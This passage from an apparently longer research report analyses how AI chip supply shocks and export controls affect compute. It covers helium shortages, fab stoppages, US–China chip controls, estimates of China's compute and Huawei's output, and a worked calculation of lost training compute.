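| Who gets the remaining helium | Predicted output of Taiwanese fabs |
|---|---|
| Each fab can buy only from its remaining suppliers, at the old quantities | 12% of normal |
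| Other producers replace part of Qatar's supply, as in the ESRI | 57% |
| Every buyer in the world receives a third less | 67% |
| Chipmakers buy what they need before other users | 100% |

In the second row, Qatar has a third of the world market, so its replaceability factor is 33 ÷ 67, or 0.49. Taiwan then loses 0.49 × 88%, or about 43%, of its helium. The last row is by far the closest to what happened.

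A model needs one elasticity of substitution between different inputs and another between suppliers of the same input. Helium is an example. Almost nothing can replace it in a fab. A physicist quoted by Marketplace said that neon might work but could cost 10,000 times as much. The elasticity between helium and other inputs is therefore close to zero, but American helium can replace Qatari helium almost perfectly. A modeller who used the near-zero elasticity for both would predict that chip production would collapse if Qatari supply stopped.

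By switching to US helium, Asian chipmakers have taken on a new concentration risk (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). A network map from 2025 would overstate Taiwan's dependence on Qatar and understate its dependence on the United States, so it would also be a poor guide to the next helium shortage.

Epoch AI's forecast proved right about chip production, and this is one of the few cases where someone published a forecast before the outcome was known. However, the forecast tested reasoning about prices and profits, not a network model. The case also provides little evidence about what would happen if a fab stopped. High profits helped chipmakers buy helium that already existed elsewhere, but if TSMC lost the only production line for a processor, Nvidia could not buy that processor from anyone else at any price.

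### No long stoppage at a leading plant

No plant that makes the leading AI processors has stopped for months. TSMC's advanced fabs recovered from both earthquakes within days, and the stoppages that lasted for weeks or months in 2021 affected older kinds of chips. These cases are therefore a biased sample for forecasting a serious loss.

Short stoppages can be especially misleading because stocks hide their effects. Suppose a chip designer has 30 days' worth of processors in stock, and its supplier can't make up for lost production. The designer would lose no sales from a three-day or 25-day stoppage, but would lose 60 days of sales from a 90-day one. A forecaster who had seen only the two shorter stoppages would conclude that stoppages do no harm.

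TSMC's own inventory would provide less protection than its size suggests. The company reported 87 days of inventory in July 2026, but a contract chipmaker's inventory is largely wafers still in production. An accident that destroyed a fab would destroy many of those wafers too.

The Renesas fire is probably the closest precedent for losing a leading logic fab for months, because customers needed particular chips that other plants could not quickly make. But Renesas restarted its line after a month, whereas replacing a whole fab would take years. A model fitted to any of these accidents would have to extrapolate far beyond its data.

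## What export controls have done to chip supply and compute

A fire at a chip plant reduces the world's supply of chips, but an export control can leave production unchanged and let other customers buy what the banned ones would have bought. Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips a month, of which American developers buy 80 and Chinese companies buy 20. If a fire cuts production by a fifth and every buyer loses the same share, the Americans get 64. If the United States instead bans sales to China and American developers buy all the withheld chips, they get 100, or 90 if smugglers still bring half of the withheld chips into China. A model that treats the ban as a loss of 20 chips would show American developers losing compute or, at best, getting the same amount as before.

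Companies can also prepare for an export control in ways they can't prepare for a fire, because governments often signal controls months ahead. Those in the target country buy extra stock before the control takes effect. Afterwards they smuggle in restricted goods, redesign their products to avoid the missing part, or pay domestic firms to make it. Sellers redesign their own products to stay within the limits. The target's government may retaliate, and may refuse the goods when they become available again.

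### From the control to the data centre

How soon an export control affects computing power depends on which step of the supply chain it interrupts. The table uses the production and installation times given earlier and assumes nobody holds inventory.

| Control on | Soonest effect on installed compute |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Within about 3 months |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | About 5 months |
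| Chemicals and other raw materials | About 7 months |
| Chipmaking machines | More than a year |

Stockpiles can greatly lengthen these times. Before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks. According to Epoch AI, that was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and would last into 2026.

Export controls on chipmaking machines work slowly but are hard to get around. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. SMIC therefore needs at least 1.8 times as many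 wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

A government can act faster by controlling AI models instead of hardware. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The directive removed no computing power, but it shows that a control can affect many more people than it targets.

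### Chemicals, magnets and car chips

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a material for displays. Japan supplied over 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports.

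Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. This is weak evidence that they could replace Japanese photoresist, because Japan approved the first shipments within about five weeks. Hydrogen fluoride is a better test, since Japanese exports of it to South Korea fell to zero in August. The chipmakers used their stocks, bought from other countries and approved acid from South Korean producers. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, but by then South Korea was importing over 80% less Japanese hydrogen fluoride than in 2018. A model that restored the old supply links when the controls ended would have overestimated these imports.

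In April 2025, in response to US tariff increases, China began to require licenses to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week. Exports recovered after trade talks. In October China announced much wider rules, with special scrutiny of sales for advanced chipmaking, but after a truce with the United States it suspended them for a year.

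Chipmaking equipment contains such magnets, so a long cutoff could eventually slow the growth of chip production. TSMC showed no sign of this, and its revenue kept growing over the following year. That rules out a large stoppage but is little evidence of what a ban lasting several years would do.

The Nexperia dispute did more immediate damage. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes basic transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents each. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's major decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers warned of stoppages. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

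It was reasonable to assume fixed proportions between inputs and output for those few weeks, as in the 2021 chip shortage. A map that listed Nexperia as a Dutch supplier would not have shown the risk, because the blocked step was in China, although the wafers came from Europe. The model would also have needed the length of the dispute as an input, and that depended on negotiations between governments.

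### Nvidia's redesigned chips

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on arithmetic performance and on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100. A year later the government banned those too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The table shows the estimates of legal Chinese purchases in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

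| Nvidia chip | Legal sales ended | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

For its first year, the control hardly limited the arithmetic performance of the chips that China could buy. The H20 did limit it, but making H20s also reduced the world's total computing power. An H20 takes roughly as much silicon, memory and packaging as an H100 and provides only 15% of the computing power. If Nvidia had used the same components to make 1.5 million H100s, the world would have had about 1.3 million more H100-equivalents, roughly twice SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025. This overstates the practical loss, because the H20 has fast memory and, as ChinaTalk notes, may be better than an H100 for running finished models,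 though it is much less capable for training.

In April 2025 the United States required a license for the H20 as well, which froze Nvidia's orders. Over the next three months, smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States reversed course in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

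### The H200 and the condition on American supply

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Under a rule that followed in January 2026, officials review license applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The rule applies to chips below a set level of processing performance, as JD Supra explains. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and officials still presume they will refuse licenses for shipments to China from other countries. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% import duty.

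The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China won't divert foundry capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests testing this condition by converting the number of exported chips into the amounts of memory, packaging and wafers they use.

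The test matters because many of the exported chips seem to have gone unused. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 141 gigabytes each, they contain as much memory as about 294,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. If a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, those B300s would have provided about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The calculation assumes that memory was the scarce input and that memory makers could have supplied it in the form a B300 needs. If both assumptions hold, the exports reduced what American customers could buy. A certification about foundry capacity might not reveal this, because foundries don't make the memory stacks.

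The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. At about $25,000 a chip, that would be only 96,000, although Nvidia may have recorded other sales earlier. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments and planned no more.

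Chinese companies wanted the chips much more than their government did. By late October, unofficial sellers were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A forecaster who assumed that the January rule ended the shortage would have greatly overestimated China's supply.

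Chips outside mainland China can still serve Chinese companies over the internet, and the United States moved to restrict this access in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule that requires licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries must also identify their end users. Cutting off a data centre customer takes effect almost immediately and frees the chips for other customers.

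### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not smuggled ones. ChinaTalk adds up several categories of compute and estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold.

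| What the total includes | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.36 | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 | 14% |

On these figures, all the AI chips in China together have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone had. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the needs of Chinese models, is nearly the same. This agreement gives the first estimate some support, but its 90% range is wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

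Rented capacity is the least certain category, at 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. That seems mistaken for a run entirely inside one data centre in Malaysia, where the distance to the engineers hardly matters. The November rule makes more sense if American officials think such training is possible.

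Analysts also disagree about how much compute has been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, while ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Their estimates of the number of chips are closer, but Epoch AI assumes that more of them were Nvidia's powerful Blackwell models.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled compute in two ways. The first started from criminal charges and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median was 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, and its median was 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and reporters uncover, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

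Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap fits the smuggling cases, but the trade statistics don't show how many AI chips the servers contained.

### What limits Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The next table breaks down Huawei's expected output by the source of its memory.

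| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM smuggled later | 80,000 |
| Slower memory, in a redesigned chip | 750,000 |

A model that assumes fixed proportions and no foreign memory would predict 240,000 chips, or 16% of Epoch AI's estimate, even with the right figure for Chinese HBM. Some of the chips in that estimate use slower memory and are poorly suited to training, because Huawei designed them for one stage of running finished models. Even excluding those chips, the model would predict less than a third of the remaining output.

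Huawei got around the controls on logic chips too. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC stopped supplying the company that had officially ordered chips matching Huawei's design, and it reported the case to the authorities.

Some of these workarounds are temporary. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, although Chinese memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the gap in memory shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

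By then, controls on memory would matter less and controls on chipmaking machines more, since Huawei's chips would fall further behind in performance. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### The missing no-controls comparison

None of these estimates shows how much the controls reduced China's compute, because that requires an estimate of how much China would have had without them. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia, but without the controls Chinese companies might have bought more from Nvidia and less from Huawei. The counts of China's chips include no baseline for comparison.

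Blablová and Rahman compare China before and after the export controls. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before, and its chief executive said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives a somewhat higher figure. The before-and-after comparison counts the whole fall as an effect of the controls, even though China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022.

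*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best export-controlled chips with the best that China may buy, and finds that recent policy changes cut the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This gap measures the quality of the chips that American law allows, but China's supply depends just as much on how many it receives.

Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing* uses data from 2004 to 2015 to estimate how contract chipmakers compete, then simulates the profits of a TSMC fab with and without American export controls and other policies. Across the scenarios, the policies cut profits by $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. The model allows prices and orders to adjust, which the other comparisons don't, but it measures profits rather than compute, and its data end before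 the AI boom.

Even for one chip, the estimate of how much compute China lost can more than double depending on what it is assumed to have bought instead. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. If it had bought the same number of H100s, it would have had about 1.3 million more H100-equivalents. If it had spent the same money on H100s at $25,000 each, it would have had 720,000, a gain of 500,000. Neither calculation accounts for whether Nvidia could have made the extra H100s or whether American developers would have gone without them.

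### Trade restrictions in network models

*Propagation of Overseas Economic Shocks through Global Supply Chains* (Inoue and Todo, 2022), the most relevant simulation of import cuts, simulates cuts to Japanese firms' imports from various regions and follows the shortages through domestic supply links. The loss grew exponentially with the size and length of the cut, and depended more on the importers' position in the domestic network than on the value of their imports. Electrical parts from Asia were especially important.

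Unlike the earthquake model, this one lets firms find new suppliers. Simulated losses fell sharply even when a firm could switch only to its competitors' suppliers. Switching this way helps with ordinary parts, but much less with HBM, because Chinese chip designers are all short of it.

The simulation takes the size and length of the cut as given, and both are hard to know for an export control. The United States banned all HBM sales to China at the end of 2024, but stockpiles and smuggling kept much of Huawei's production going through 2025. Simulated losses grow so quickly with the size of the cut that a modeller who entered the legal restriction instead of the actual fall in supply could be wrong by a large factor. The model also covers only Japanese firms, so it can't show who buys the goods that Japan no longer receives.

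Elliott and Jackson's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* measures power as the ratio of harm abroad to harm at home. Two countries can both have high power over each other, as the United States and China do through AI chips and rare earths. The measure can identify where retaliation would hurt, but it doesn't predict whether a government will retaliate.

The ratio can be meaningless for compute. If American chip designers buy the memory that China can't, the United States gains computing power from its own restriction, so there is no American harm to divide by. The measure also describes the short run, before the target has time to redesign its chips or build memory plants. In both models the target wants the goods and can't get them, so neither would have predicted that Beijing would leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese companies paid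 triple for H200s on the grey market.

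## From lost chips to lost training compute: a worked calculation

Production network models estimate lost sales, but a forecast for AI developers has to be in computing power. To convert one to the other, a forecaster has to work out how many AI chips are lost in a stoppage, when data centres run short, how far the compute stock falls below its expected path, and how much of that shortfall affects the training of new models. The example used here is an accident that cuts world output of advanced logic wafers by 10% for three months.

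### From wafers to AI chips

AI chip output is the minimum of what the available dies, memory and packaging allow. If logic is the scarce input, the loss depends on who gets the remaining wafers. Let *L* be the share of wafers lost and *s* the share that AI chip designers normally use. AI chip output then falls by

max(0, (*L* − (1 − *s*)) ÷ *s*) if AI designers get all they want before anyone else,

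*L* if every customer loses the same percentage, and

min(1, *L* ÷ *s*) if AI designers bear the whole loss.

In 2025 the four largest designers used about 12% of advanced wafers. If the accident removes 10% of all advanced wafers, these designers lose none of their supply in the first case, 10% in the second and 83% (10 ÷ 12) in the third.

Something close to the third case could happen at first if the stopped plant made mainly AI processors. TSMC could reassign capacity at its other plants to AI designers, but it can't turn a half-finished phone chip into an AI processor, so the designers would have to wait for new wafers to go through the whole production process.

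The next table repeats the calculation for other inputs, each with a 10% loss. The shares are the estimates by Epoch AI and by Chiam and colleagues given earlier.

| Input that loses 10% | AI's normal share | AI designers served first | Equal cuts | AI designers bear it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers, 2025 | 12% | 0% | 10% | 83% |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2026 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 17% |
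| 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 | 86% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| Packaging, late 2025 | 84% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory, late 2025 | 97% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

For memory, the answer is between 7% and 10% regardless of who gets priority, because AI designers already buy nearly all of it. The zero for packaging is misleading because part of the capacity that the four designers don't use goes to other makers of AI chips, such as Meta and Microsoft. Taking that capacity would only shift the loss to them. A forecaster can therefore expect a 10% loss of packaging to remove close to 10% of AI chips, at least while packaging is scarce, but can't predict the effect of a 10% loss of logic wafers nearly as precisely.

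Diverting wafers from phone makers and other customers can also offset only part of a large loss for AI designers. TechNode describes the Fab 18 complex in southern Taiwan as TSMC's main base for 3-nanometre production, so one earthquake could stop far more than a tenth of that production. If half of all 3-nanometre production stopped and AI designers had priority for the rest, they would lose 17% of their wafers in 2026. They would lose 42% in 2027, because other customers would have far fewer wafers to give up.

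Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers due to go to phone makers in 2026 would, if reassigned, be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, provided the designers could also get memory and packaging. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. By comparison, a tenth of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity is about 17,000 wafers a month.

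The next step is to convert the number of lost chips into lost computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Losing 80,000 average TPUs would therefore have removed about 165,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter and 200,000 in the third. A model that counts only chips or wafers would underestimate the computing power lost if the plant that makes the newest designs failed.

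### When data centres run short

The calculation so far assumes 16 weeks between making logic dies and shipping the finished chip, a figure published by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's more detailed methodology instead gives 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from when the wafer is finished. If installation takes another three months, the 10-week figure means data centres would run short after a little over five months instead of nearly seven.

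The shorter delay applies to an accident that destroys the wafers in production, because finished wafers then immediately stop leaving the plant. If the plant can finish the wafers it has but can't start new ones, the shortage arrives later. The packaging delay of about 8 weeks starts when a chip enters the packaging line, so a fire that destroyed the chips on that line would reduce shipments in less than 8 weeks.

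Stocks add to these delays, though less than company accounts suggest. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, at cost. Unfinished chips made up $8.8 billion of this, but they add no extra protection because the delays already include their time in the factories. Finished products made up another $8.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that about $2.45 billion of that was some 700,000 H200s that Nvidia probably meant to sell in China. It also estimates that data centre processors made up 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory. That leaves $4 billion to $5 billion of finished AI chips for other customers. Nvidia was using about $1 billion of components a week, so this was four or five weeks' supply.

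The remaining $3.8 billion was raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that memory made up half of the raw materials meant for AI chips. On that assumption, Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of memory, enough for three weeks at its average rate of use in 2025 and for less time at the rate it had reached by December. Manufacturing partners may also hold stocks for Google and Amazon, but these would not appear in the two companies' accounts.

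In the example, losing 10% of deliveries for 13 weeks removes 1.3 weeks' worth of chips. Nvidia could cover its share of that loss from finished stock without delaying any deliveries. If deliveries stopped completely for 13 weeks, its stock could cover only about a third of its loss. The next steps leave out inventories, so the example's result is an upper estimate.

### From missing deliveries to a smaller stock

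The effect on the compute stock depends on how fast the stock was growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, total computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. Growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure covers new chips rather than the whole stock, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate. In November, Epoch AI put growth in computing capacity over a year at 2.6 times, which is almost the same.

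Suppose the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, a share *c* of deliveries goes missing for *h* years, and deliveries then return to their old path. At a time *t*, measured in years from the start of the interruption and after its end, the stock is below its expected path by

*c* × (*g*^*h* − 1) ÷ *g*^*t*.

The shortfall is the number of missing chips divided by the expected stock, so a fixed number of missing chips matters less as the expected stock grows. If the stock is expected to grow by a factor of *g* = 2.5 per year, a complete three-month halt removes additions equal to 26% of the original stock. By the end of the halt, the stock should have been 1.26 times its original size, so it is 20% too small. A year after the halt began, it should have been 2.5 times its original size, and the same missing chips make it 10% too small.

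| Length of a complete halt in deliveries | Shortfall when it ends | Shortfall one year after it began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 3% |
| 3 months | 20% | 10% |
| 6 months | 37% | 23% |
| 12 months | 60% | 60% |

With the older doubling time of seven months, a three-month halt would leave the stock 26% below its path when deliveries resumed, instead of 20%. But after a year the shortfall would be about 10% either way, because faster growth means that a halt removes more chips but later deliveries dilute the loss more quickly. A forecaster estimating compute a year ahead therefore doesn't need to know the growth rate very accurately.

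Whether deliveries return to their old path matters much more. They can return to it only if chipmakers kept expanding during the halt. If repairs also delay all their new capacity by three months, every later delivery comes three months late, and the stock stays 20% below its expected path for as long as it grows at this rate. A destroyed plant would take longer still to replace. Epoch AI estimates that even a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. If 10% of deliveries were lost for two years, the stock would end up 8.4% below its expected path, compared with 2.0% if they were lost for three months.

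In the example, the world's compute stock after three months is 2.0% (10% × 20%) lower than it would otherwise have been. Nine months later, the gap is 1.0%.

### Who gives up computing power

The five leading developers would not necessarily lose the same percentage of their compute as the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that together they had access to less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could possibly make up for lost chips by taking over some that others use. Suppose the five have 45% of the world's stock when a complete three-month halt leaves it 20% smaller than expected. They would need 57% of the remaining stock to keep to their plans, which would leave all other users with 37% less computing power than they expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives large AI companies' ability to take a bigger share of existing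 chips as one reason to expect their compute to keep growing in the near term despite slow fab construction.

Computing capacity can move quickly between companies, even competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal increased Anthropic's compute without any new chips, but the capacity came from another of the five leading developers, so their combined total did not change.

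This reserve is shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, outbidding other users could hardly make up for a loss of new chips.

Fast-growing developers also fall further behind plan if they can't get other people's chips. A developer whose computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would be 29% below plan after three months without new chips, compared with 20% for the world as a whole. Spending figures from 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are still growing quickly. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

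### What developers stop doing

A developer with too few chips can cut the final training runs that produce its models, the experiments that precede them, or the service it provides to users. On the OpenAI figures given earlier, research and development takes about half of a developer's compute, and final runs take something like 5%. If such a developer has 20% less compute than planned, it could respond in any of these ways:

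| What the developer cuts | Fall in compute for final training runs |
|---|---|
| Experiments or service to users, but not final runs | 0% |
| Everything by the same percentage | 20% |
| Research and final runs equally, but not service to users | 40% |
| Final runs first | 100% |

The last choice makes little commercial sense, because the developer would cancel its next model to protect experiments for later ones. The third is more plausible, because users bring in the revenue that pays for the chips and their demand is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage of computing power for AI agents that work with long inputs, with higher prices for the best models and ordinary users moving to smaller ones. A developer could also free chips for training by serving more people with a smaller model.

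Because final training runs use such a small share of a developer's compute, a developer could keep them growing for more than a year without new chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a developer raised the share of its compute that goes to final runs from 5% to 50%, it could train with ten times as much compute on the same chips, enough for about 17 months of growth at that rate. This agrees with Epoch AI's judgment that developers could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years by giving training a larger share. Doing so would severely squeeze experiments and service to users, which would have to fit into the remaining half.

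The developer could also let the run take longer. With 20% fewer chips, a 90-day run takes about 113 days and uses the same number of operations. The model arrives about three weeks late, and at fivefold growth a year, the expected size of a frontier training run rises by about 10% in that time. The loss is therefore zero if the question is about the compute in a particular model, but about 10% if it is about the compute in the largest model by a particular date, so a forecaster has to decide which question to answer.

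Keeping old chips in service would help very little. Chips sold in 2022 total about 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data, which are incomplete for that year. That is 1.4% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Even if developers had planned to scrap all of those chips, keeping them would have replaced less than a week of new deliveries.

### If power or money is the limit

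The calculation has assumed that every delivered chip goes to work. If data centres lack electricity, or their owners lack money, installations are again the minimum of several quantities:

new computing power = min(chips delivered, chips that data centres can power, chips that buyers can pay for).

Suppose a tenth of the chips due this quarter would have waited in a warehouse for a power connection. An accident that removed a tenth of deliveries would then not reduce training compute until those connections were ready.

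Chips seem to have been scarcer than power in 2026. According to Stratechery, when TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed the shortage on chips rather than power, he was repeating what he had been told by a cloud company that buys from one of TSMC's customers. The company said it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier. It had some reason to say this, since it wanted more chips. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it unlikely that energy will stop the growth of training before 2030, although the largest runs may need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then.

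Money may become the limit sooner. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took most of the operating profits of the biggest cloud companies. If investors became less willing to pay for growth, demand for chips would fall, and the loss of a plant would matter less. A network model that holds demand constant would wrongly attribute to the accident a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

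### Which number matters most

Three of the steps depend on a decision about who goes without: TSMC divides wafers among its customers, cloud companies divide chips among theirs, and each developer divides compute among its projects. All three can be expressed as the same kind of ratio,

*b* = share of the loss that a user bears ÷ share of the supply it normally uses.

The ratio is 0 for a protected user and 1 if everyone loses the same percentage. For AI designers who normally use 12% of wafers and bear the whole loss, it is 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.3. If *T* stands for the growth term from the formula for the stock, the whole calculation becomes

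fall in compute for final training runs = *L* × *b*₁ × *T* × *b*₂ × *b*₃,

where *b*₁ is for AI chip designers, *b*₂ for the five leading developers and *b*₃ for final training runs. In the example, *L* is 10%, *T* is 0.20 when deliveries resume, and equal cuts make all three ratios 1. The result is 2.0%. The table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Range | Fall in compute for final training runs |
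|---|---|---|
| AI designers' part of the lost wafers | none to all | 0% to 17% |
| Length of the interruption | 1 to 12 months | 0.7% to 6.0% |
| Growth of the stock | 2 to 3.3 times a year | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Leading developers' part of the lost chips | none to all | 0% to 4.5% |
| Final runs' part of a developer's shortage | none to all | 0% to 41% |

The developer's choice of which uses of compute to cut produces the widest range of losses, but only because the upper end assumes that the company would sacrifice its next model before slowing any experiments. If the developer spares its users and cuts research and final runs equally, training compute falls by 4%. Among plausible outcomes, the division of wafers matters most, followed by the length of the interruption. The growth rate, which Epoch AI has measured better than any other input, matters least.

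For packaging, by contrast, the length of the interruption matters more than how TSMC divides the remaining capacity. AI designers already use most of the packaging capacity, so their share of the loss can move the result only from 2.0% to 2.4%, unless other customers give up capacity to them.

Each of these ranges assumes equal cuts everywhere else, but the decisions may be correlated. If TSMC, the cloud companies and the developers all consider a shortage serious, each might protect frontier training, and the loss would be close to zero. A government could also reverse that priority by reserving chips for military or medical use. Both outcomes depend on decisions that the structure of the supply network does not determine.

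### Estimates for a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be the largest plausible shock to this supply chain, but published estimates of its effect on compute are much rougher than those of its effect on GDP. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a Chinese invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips and harm its AI development much more than China's, but does not estimate how much compute would be lost.

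The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one earlier estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The essay's own discussion is openly speculative and includes a request for proper modelling by people who know more.

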